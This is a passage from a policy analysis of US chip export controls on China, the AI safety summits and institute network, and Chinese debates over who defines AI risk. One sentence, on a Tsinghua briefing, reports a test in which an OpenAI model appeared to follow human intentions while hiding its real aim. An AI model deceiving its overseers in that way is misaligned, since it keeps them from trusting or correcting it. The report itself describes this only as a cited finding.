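The day after the announcement, the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning said Washington was acting "out of the need to maintain its sci-tech hegemony", according to Macau Daily Times' *Gov't lashes out at latest US export controls on chips* (2022). ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls* records that the following week she accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security to hobble Chinese companies. Her charge of hegemony fits Sullivan's speech better than the bureau's announcement. She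 hardly needed to allege a hidden motive, because Sullivan had said publicly that he wanted the largest possible lead.

Nvidia soon began selling China the A800 and H800. These chips matched the processing speed of its best chips, but their slower chip-to-chip connections put them just outside the 2022 limits. The bureau closed the gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the test of connection speed. It also added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, to the Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the new rules kept their focus on military applications. China's Commerce Ministry called the rules "unilateral bullying", China Daily (2023) reported.

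Washington saw the H800 as a loophole because it was nearly as good as the H100 for training large models. In the Chinese view, companies had bought what the rules allowed, and the rules had then changed. They changed again in December 2024, when the bureau issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools.

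### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, during its last full week in office. Of the US chip export controls, this rule came closest to an AI safety measure. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. The rule also introduced the first US export controls on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. These controls covered the most advanced models whose developers had not published the weights.

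The bureau wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted "safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The White House warned at the time that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out major cyberattacks, both of which are catastrophic risks. But it also said it wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails", and Chinese scholars such as Su and Jia thought the sorting of countries looked like a Cold War bloc.

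The rule did not last long enough to protect anyone. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Officials complained that the rule would stifle American innovation and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier, but they did not argue that the dangers had gone away. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the formal repeal in November 2026 also removed the control on model weights. Removing that control gives some support to the selective-use claim, although companies have commercial reasons to guard their weights anyway, so the loss may be small.

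### The H20 ban and its price

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rules. Its total processing performance (TPP) was only about 2,400, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, because Chinese buyers might use it in a supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

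By July the administration had changed its mind about selling the H20 to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the chip had been a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with Beijing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said America should sell the Chinese enough chips for their developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", and described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China.

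This payment is hard to reconcile with a security rationale. If the H20 would help the Chinese army, Nvidia's paying Washington 15 per cent would not change that, and if the chip was too weak to matter, the April ban was unnecessary. The best defence of the administration is that it had come to think selling the chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, and that the fee was a separate way to raise money for the taxpayer. That position is coherent, but it is an argument about keeping a lead rather than about security. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, also objected, warning against a precedent that would encourage the government to license technology that improved China's AI.

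In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to any business in which they held at least half the shares. The bureau suspended the rule for a year in November, after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

China bargained in the same way, suspending its newest controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. When it announced those controls in October, China's Ministry of Commerce insisted that they were "not export bans" and that eligible buyers would get licences. Americans say much the same about their own rules. The H20 sales are good evidence that Washington will trade a security restriction for money or concessions, but they don't show that it differs from Beijing in this respect.

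### Location tracking and the questioning of Nvidia

Smugglers had been moving restricted chips into China through other Asian countries. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to equip controlled chips with location verification, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea.

One simple method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai. The method doesn't reveal what the chip is computing or let anyone switch it off.

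On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" in its H20 chip. The regulator cited the calls in Congress for chip tracking, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches, and its security chief argued that building them in would help hackers.

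Chinese concerns extend beyond location because a chip runs on software that its maker can update, and a Chinese regulator cannot easily check that a new function reports only the chip's position. There are also precedents for covert surveillance through American hardware. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and planted surveillance devices in it. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers.

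Beijing also had a commercial reason to scare buyers away from Nvidia, because Huawei wanted their orders. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. Outsiders can't tell how much of the alarm was real. It does much the same damage to AI safety either way, because many ideas for verifying an international AI agreement depend on chips that can prove where they are or how their owners use them.

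### The opening to the H200

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far better chip than the H20, with the US government taking a 25 per cent cut. The administration later collected this as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20, which Washington had blocked nine months earlier.

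The bureau's conditions were meant to protect the supply of chips to American customers as well as national security. Exporters had to certify that American customers would not have to wait, and that no factory capacity needed for American orders would go to Chinese ones. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before export to confirm that they were no more powerful than the exporter had stated. Exporters also had to show that the sale broke no rule on military users, and Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

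None of the conditions required safety testing of the models that buyers trained on these chips. The bureau's stated objective was to maintain America's "technological superiority", and it said the conditions should keep the destination's computing capabilities from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This is the best documentary evidence for the lock-in claim, because an American regulator wrote the ranking of the two countries into a licensing rule.

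Even so, a US government determined to shut China out would be unlikely to offer it half as many H200s as US companies buy. Beijing was cautious about accepting them. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officers had orders to block the H200, and later that month that the authorities had approved some purchases.

### The rule before the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the administration restricted the rental of advanced American chips over the internet. Chinese companies could not freely import the best of these chips, but they had been able to use them remotely in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country on the restricted list. The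 Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this limit to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, nearly three times the limit.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed, so a data centre that later starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company needs authorisation. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now require licences because the Commerce Department considers smuggling from those countries more likely than normal. The restriction on data centres does not apply to the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use.

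In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and to keep sensitive technologies from threatening American national security. The size limit and the exemption for recommendation systems would suit a rule aimed at keeping Chinese frontier developers behind just as well as one aimed at dangerous frontier models. The announcement did not mention the dangers of the models themselves.

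The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion, and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* suggested these might include new limits on rare earths once the truce covering them expires in January 2027.

The rule exempts eligible American companies while restricting those of other countries. Chen Hong, of East China Normal University, told the Global Times that this proved commercial interest and technological dominance were part of the calculation. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in South-East Asia, which supports his argument. But it applies to the licences for the five countries, and American recipients must report monthly to use it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department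 Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Washington can also inspect and punish its own companies more easily than foreign ones, so a regulator who cared only about smuggling might have made the same distinction.

Beijing kept the chip dispute out of the leaders' discussion of AI risk. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, but did not mention the chip restrictions. Chinese officials evidently don't see every conversation about AI safety as an extension of the chip controls.

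### Who supplied the safety argument

Of these measures, only the Diffusion Rule came with a prominent official warning about catastrophic misuse, and the United States never enforced the rule. Officials otherwise cited the Chinese military, human rights, smuggling or American leadership.

People outside government, and some who later entered it, had broader worries. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden controls partly to a network around the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. One member, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford before joining the White House. The think tank and the RAND Corporation, another influential source of ideas, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder.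 Some heads of AI labs also argued for tighter controls.

This history gives Chinese critics a real connection between the AI safety movement and the chip controls. But the argument that Transformer describes as most influential was about competition between countries. Officials came to fear that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work, might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whichever country built it first. A person can hold this view without worrying that AI might escape human control. Many of the same people had both worries, though, which makes it hard for observers in Beijing to tell which one motivated them.

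Chip controls are poor evidence for the pretext claim, at least where AI safety is the alleged pretext. American officials did not need to exaggerate catastrophic AI risk to restrict chips, because they had a military argument and said openly that they wanted to lead. Chinese ministries rarely claim otherwise. In September 2025, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities* accused Washington of using a "pretext", but that pretext was "international order and national security", not AI safety. The controls are much stronger evidence for the lock-in claim. Because of them, a Chinese listener may also hear a later American proposal to limit computing power for safety as more of the same policy.

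### The small yard and the time it buys

Sullivan's standard reply to the charge of containment was "small yard, high fence". In July 2023 he said he wanted "a small yard of restrictions on technology with national security implications" behind a high fence, according to Fortune's *China export controls on chip metals self-defeating, says Jake Sullivan* (2023). In a speech that April he had rejected Beijing's phrase "technology blockade". "We are not cutting off trade," he said, pointing to record US-China trade the year before, The Hindu reported. In October 2024 he still said that the yard was small and that Washington was "not looking to expand it needlessly", according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024).

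The controls leave most trade between the two countries alone, and China can still buy ordinary chips for cars, phones and appliances. But they have expanded since 2022 to cover more chips, memory, chipmaking tools and now rented computing power, and the share of trade affected is a poor measure of how much they hurt China. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, called advanced chips "foundational" and counted computing among the "force multipliers" for technology as a whole. Because the restricted technology is so important, China will take little comfort from being able to buy other goods.

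The other reply is that slowing China gives American developers more time to work on safety. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead would let them use some of it to make powerful systems safe, while in a close race neither side could risk a pause. This is the best safety case for chip controls, and it holds even if Chinese developers are as careful as American ones, provided the leader actually stops and uses the time. No export rule obliges an American lab to do so, so Beijing has no way to tell whether its rival wants the lead for safety or simply wants to stay ahead. The controls may also make the two governments less willing to agree to a joint slowdown, which would be a more reliable way to gain time.

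### How far the controls slowed Chinese developers

The time argument fails if the controls don't slow China down. Chen says they raise the cost of training AI but cannot cap China's growth, though he offers no figures. Chinese developers have been more open about the difficulty. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its late 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power.

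Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. A gap that small is hard to call a blockade, and it leaves little time to make advanced AI safe. The effect of the controls is unclear because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Chinese labs also have less money, which would tend to widen the gap. According to Transformer, Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion through funding rounds and a public offering, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Chinese companies had stocks of chips bought before the rules tightened, and some distilled American models, which would tend to narrow the gap.

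Critics warned in 2022 that the controls would backfire by sending Nvidia's Chinese revenue to Chinese chip designers, who had never had enough customers to catch up. Part of this has happened. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. But the limits on chipmaking tools hold back the factories that Chinese designers need. A Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output. Chinese companies also kept renting American chips abroad, in large enough quantities that Washington wrote a rule against it. They would have had little reason to rent them if Huawei could have supplied enough chips.

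## Summits, safety institutes and the contest over who defines AI risk

Export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. The international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 raised a different worry in China, that the attending countries would decide which AI systems count as dangerous and that rules based on their decision would later apply to Chinese developers. Chinese writers discuss this in terms of *huayuquan*, or discourse power, the ability to set the terms, categories and agenda used to discuss and regulate an issue.

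### Where the idea comes from

The word *huayuquan* combines *huayu* (discourse) with *quan*, which can mean either a right or a power. An official who asks for more *huayuquan* may want a fair hearing, or may want other countries to adopt China's terms, and listeners often can't tell which. Chinese academics drew partly on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that accepted ways of talking about a subject give some people power over others. The Communist Party uses the idea more practically. In December 2015 Xi Jinping told a conference on Party schools that a backward country gets beaten, a poor one goes hungry and one without a voice gets scolded. He said China had largely solved the first two problems but not the third. Two months earlier the Party's Central Committee had called for more "institutional discourse power" in global economic governance, meaning influence inside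 the bodies that write the rules.

Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) applied this thinking to AI in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends and new developments in the global security governance of AI"), which Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published before Britain announced its summit. They write mainly about military AI. In their view, the United States and Europe use "soft rules", such as voluntary principles and codes of good practice, to build up their own advantage, and use their position in international bodies to form "small circles" against China.

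As evidence, Zhu and Su map the membership of three bodies: the OECD, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada proposed. In their map, the G7 countries, Australia and India are core members of all three, while China and Russia take part only in the G20's AI principles. Zhu and Su write that the White House at first resisted the Global Partnership as too cautious. The French digital minister, Cédric O, told an American official that Western countries needed common rules if they did not want a Chinese model in which governments use AI to control people. Zhu and Su conclude that Washington joined because it feared losing its lead in rule-making.

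This is good evidence that one of the early AI governance bodies was created partly out of hostility to China. But the United States, which had the strongest AI industry, at first thought the rules would hold it back. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that it wanted to use them against China. The claim that the G20 principles put American values into an international text is also less convincing, because China endorsed them too.

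Zhu and Su argue that only large powers can develop and test advanced military AI, so smaller countries know less about its risks and contribute less to the rules. This imbalance can arise without any bad motive. Similarly, the companies that build frontier models also produce much of the evidence about how those models go wrong, and most of those companies are American.

Shortly before the British summit, Lu Chuanying, Tian Li, Feng Shuai and colleagues (2023) argued in *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* ("Building international rules for AI development"), from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, that Britain talked of a common approach to AI risk but really wanted "joint leadership" with the United States in future technologies. They also argued that it wanted to control discourse power by hosting an international regulator in London. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had indeed said that he wanted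 Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. Yet Lu and colleagues objected to the small group and its leader rather than to the ambition to lead, since they also urged China to seek the leading role in making the rules through the United Nations, where developing countries have a vote.

### How a definition of risk can end in a closed market

At the British summit, ten countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed on a short text about testing AI models, published in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The text covers much of the process from defining a risk to regulating a product. The last two steps below go beyond the text and are based on how governments commonly regulate other goods.

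1. Governments define the risk. The participants chose to look at frontier models and at capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. The companies that build such models gain influence, because nobody can discuss the danger without them. Ten companies took part in this session, all American or European.
2. Experts design the tests. Somebody has to turn "harmful capability" into tasks and pass marks, for example by checking how much a model helps a novice to launch a cyberattack. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute to do this kind of work. Governments that own such institutes gain, as do the labs that work with them, since they learn early what the tests measure.
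3. Governments agree on a standard. The participants planned "shared methodologies" and, in due course, shared standards. Companies whose existing practice becomes the model for everyone have little to change.
4. Lawmakers make the test compulsory. Large developers gain over small ones, because they can spread the cost over more customers. But the most advanced developers have to meet the duty first, since their models reach dangerous capabilities first.
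5. Regulators admit only models that hold a certificate from a laboratory they recognise. Developers gain if their own country's laboratory has that recognition. A Chinese company without it would have to let a foreign laboratory examine its model or give up the market.

A Chinese developer could therefore lose customers at the end of the process even if everyone involved cared only about safety, which makes this a version of the lock-in claim. Open models would add to the difficulty, because several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which anyone can then copy and alter. The participants wanted models tested after deployment as well as before it. If a later test goes badly, a company can fix or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published.

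A different test could favour China, however. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and its developer then has extra duties. A common estimate of training computation is six operations multiplied by the number of active parameters (the numbers the model uses in handling each word) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. DeepSeek's V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, twice the threshold. By this measure, the extra duties would apply to the older American model but not the newer Chinese one.

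A Chinese critic could still object to a threshold based on computation. If governments measure danger by computing power, American limits on China's computing power begin to look like safety policy, even though American officials mostly defended those limits on other grounds.

### What China attended and what it signed

| Meeting | Was China present? | Joint text | Did China join? |
|---|---|---|---|
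| Bletchley Park, 1 November 2023 | Yes | Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU) | Yes |
| Bletchley Park, 2 November 2023 | Disputed | Statement on safety testing (10 countries and the EU) | No |
| Seoul, leaders, 21 May 2024 | No | Seoul Declaration (10 countries and the EU) | No |
| Seoul, ministers, 22 May 2024 | Yes | Ministerial Statement (27 countries and the EU) | No |
| San Francisco, November 2024 | No | Mission statement of the institute network (9 countries and the European Commission) | No |
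| Paris, February 2025 | Yes | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | New Delhi Declaration | Yes |

The Wire China reported that Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley Park met resistance at home and from the United States, the EU and Japan. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) supported involving China cautiously, partly because several G7 leaders looked likely to stay away and China's presence would make the summit matter more. Sunak kept the invitation and argued in a speech (UK government, 2023) that a serious AI safety strategy had to involve every leading AI power from the start.

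China took an active part in the first day. The official guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session, and the delegation called for developing countries to have a larger role in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. China also signed the declaration, which warned of possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier models.

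Accounts of the second day conflict. Quartz reported that China did not attend. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) quoted the Chinese science ministry as saying that Wu was there, although he was missing from Britain's list of participants and from the group photograph. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that "like-minded" countries would hold some sessions together and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. But the ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the text on testing, so it isn't certain that Britain excluded China from that agreement. Wu's rank may also have mattered, since the other governments had sent more senior people.

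In Seoul the following May, leaders issued a declaration and a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing text at Bletchley signed the statement, so the small group from Bletchley's second day continued beyond that summit.

The ministers' meeting is harder to explain as exclusion. According to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), China attended the ministerial sessions but did not join the agreement, in which ministers promised to work out when an AI system's risk becomes "severe". The signatories of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) include India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. These countries are not a Western bloc,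 and their ministers evidently did not think the text would be used against them. China may have disliked the contents, or may have had no part in drafting them and refused for that reason.

In Paris, China signed a broad statement that the United States refused to sign, and in New Delhi both countries joined a non-binding declaration. Across the summit series, China endorsed general principles but none of the texts on thresholds, tests or joint research. If discourse power works as Chinese scholars describe, the technical work matters more than the general principles because it shapes later standards.

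### The network without China

The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together government bodies that study and test AI models. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

France helped to found the network two months before it announced its own safety institute in January 2025, so the lack of an institute does not by itself explain China's absence. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that membership grew out of the Seoul statement of intent, whose signatories Germany and Italy were potential members, and that American officials then named Kenya as the last member. Membership therefore depended on who had signed in Seoul and whom the Americans invited. *Key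 questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from the American think tank IAPS, has a section on the possible inclusion of China.

The best argument for leaving China out is that tests can reveal dangerous information, such as how a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Governments reasonably share such findings only with those they trust. This justifies keeping some results secret, but it is a much weaker reason to exclude China from discussions on how to design a reliable test or report an accident.

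Gao Longxu (2024) gave a detailed Chinese view of the network in *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* ("Looking ahead to the conference of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes"), a Tsinghua briefing from just before the first meeting. Gao treats the risks as real, describing models that could help people build biological weapons and a test in which an OpenAI model appeared to follow human intentions while hiding its real aim. Gao also expects benefits from the network, because common principles would save governments from duplicating each other's work and make it cheaper for companies to operate in several countries.

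The briefing then predicts that the network will make rival blocs more likely. Western countries would share information and standards within a "core circle", while countries in an "outer circle" would face stricter checks before they could obtain technology. Gao's example is a system that sorts models into risk levels, each with its own safety and transparency requirements. Adopting it would make Western governments look responsible, while developers elsewhere would face a longer and more burdensome process. Those developers might eventually have to choose between following the alliance's rules and developing on their own.

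China had proposed something similar, which complicates this example. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for a testing and evaluation system based on risk levels. Beijing can consistently want such levels and still object when a group that excludes it sets them, but then its complaint is about who sets the levels rather than the method.

Gao also predicts *neijuan*, or "involution", a Chinese term for competition that takes more and more effort and achieves little. Governments would hold rival summits and issue rival declarations to show leadership, without the staff or powers to put them into practice. This prediction has proved more accurate than the forecast of a tight bloc. The briefing anticipated agreements on sharing intelligence and responding to emergencies, and perhaps some binding rules, but the network remained a forum for technical cooperation. Singer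 and colleagues note that $3.8 million of the $11 million Washington had committed to the network was to come through the US foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration then largely dismantled.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's renamed institute, the UK AISI (2026), still lists the original ten members. China has remained outside the network, which is much less powerful than Gao feared.

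### China's counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) first appeared publicly at a side event of the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues trace it to Chinese experts who had taken part in international discussions of AI risk and wanted an organisation that would let them continue. Several of them spoke in favour of a Chinese institute at a Beijing conference in June 2024. The next month the Party leadership adopted the goal of creating a supervision system for AI *anquan*, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the national institute.

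The effort to create CnAISDA began before the network first met in San Francisco without China, so the association is better understood as a response to the British and American institutes than to China's exclusion from that meeting. The network's launch, which Washington had announced in May 2024, may have added urgency. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in the global discussion.

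CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. In CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Fu Ying says China chose this form so that everyone could take part and share information. Singer and colleagues add that it saved the government from picking a winner among rival institutions. The name also suits two audiences, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

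CnAISDA can represent China abroad, give foreign institutes a point of contact and raise the standing of members who worry about catastrophic risk, but it can't do what the British institute does. When Singer and colleagues described the association in June 2025, they found no sign of separate staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had about £50 million a year in government funding and more than 100 full-time employees. Some of CnAISDA's members do test models, including for dangerous chemical knowledge, but outsiders can't always judge how well. There was also no sign that the association itself would test frontier models before release. Such tests would be the most useful evidence for a foreign government deciding whether to trust Chinese safety work.

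CnAISDA's proposals in Paris were close to what the Seoul ministers wanted. Its members asked for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks". They also wanted the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". An organisation that saw such risks as a Western pretext is unlikely to have proposed this. The main differences are that CnAISDA would make the United Nations the central platform, with safety institutes in a supporting role, and would have leading AI countries help others build infrastructure and test their own systems.

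### Exclusion and its limits

The evidence that China was excluded is strongest for the institute network, and Dowden's remark supports the claim for part of Bletchley. But Chinese scientists and companies took part in other international safety efforts. Chinese scientists advised on the International AI Safety Report, the survey of evidence that Britain commissioned after Bletchley, and a member of Concordia AI joined its writing team. Zhipu AI signed the safety commitments that frontier developers made in Seoul, and two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed in Paris. A Chinese industry alliance has since written its own version, with 17 signatories including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

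Members of the network have dealt with China separately. Singapore worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. British and Chinese officials met in Beijing in May 2025, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) reports that they agreed a year later to work more closely on AI governance. The British talks suggest that Britain doesn't want to shut China out of the subject, but none of these contacts gives China a say in the tests the network develops.

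China can also shape standards elsewhere. It takes part in the main international standards organisations, and Lu and colleagues note that China Telecom led the writing of a 2021 standard on AI in telecoms at the International Telecommunication Union. Beijing has also promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and its own initiatives at the United Nations. China is thus competing for discourse power as well as complaining that others hold it.

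In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, published in China Daily, the Tsinghua scholar Dong Ting (2025) asks why experts keep agreeing that AI is dangerous while their countries go on competing as before. Dong answers that "defining AI risk has itself become a new arena for international competition". A nuclear weapon's blast and radiation can be measured, but nobody can yet prove to everyone's satisfaction what the greatest danger from AI is, so each party, China included, promotes the definition that suits it. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and a necessary partner in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on ethics builds on its experience in regulating data, and China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance.

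By the time Dong wrote, the American government had largely stopped emphasising existential risk, so this describes American labs and researchers better than it describes the government. A convenient definition can also be correct, since companies that know a danger well tend to profit from being consulted about it whether or not they exaggerate. Dong grants that risks can be real however people define them, and that technical research and contingency plans remain necessary.

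Dong is also unusual in thinking the contest useful. Governments could act as "competitive governance laboratories", trying different rules and learning from each other's results instead of waiting for a single world framework. This would suit a problem such as fake videos, where China can require labels, another country can rely on platforms, and both can compare the results. It suits the loss of control over a frontier model much less well, because other countries might suffer the consequences of one country's failed experiment before they could learn from it.

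## The American turn from safety to dominance in 2025

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. Over the next few months his administration dropped most of the official American language about AI safety but kept the chip controls. Anyone who believes that Washington used AI safety to contain China has to explain why it kept the controls after dropping that language.

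### From Biden's order to Trump's

Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. Its toughest requirement was that American companies notify the government when training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and share the results of their safety tests. Another provision directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department drafted the rule in January 2024 but had not completed it when Biden left office. The rule would have helped the government monitor Chinese developers who rented American chips, but it wouldn't have stopped them from training models.

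Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order does not mention China, and the word "safe" appears in it only where it cites the title of Biden's order. Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance, and to give him an action plan within 180 days.

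The United States already wanted to lead under Biden, and in 2022 Sullivan called for the largest possible lead in advanced chips. But Biden ran a safety programme while pursuing that lead, and Trump thought the programme was slowing America down.

### Paris and the renamed institutes

Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to foreign governments at the Paris summit in February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also said, more bluntly, that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

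Vance also argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". This is the lock-in claim, but with American start-ups rather than China as the party held back. He did not extend the argument to foreigners. Later in the speech, in a passage excerpted in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI for censorship, surveillance and military purposes, and promised to block them "full stop".

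The United States and Britain then declined to join more than 60 countries, including China, in signing the summit's statement (Associated Press, 2025). The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Their refusal is limited evidence of their views on catastrophic risk, because the statement was mostly about making AI "open", "inclusive" and "ethical", as Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* describes it. Several safety researchers had criticised it for including so little on the worst dangers.

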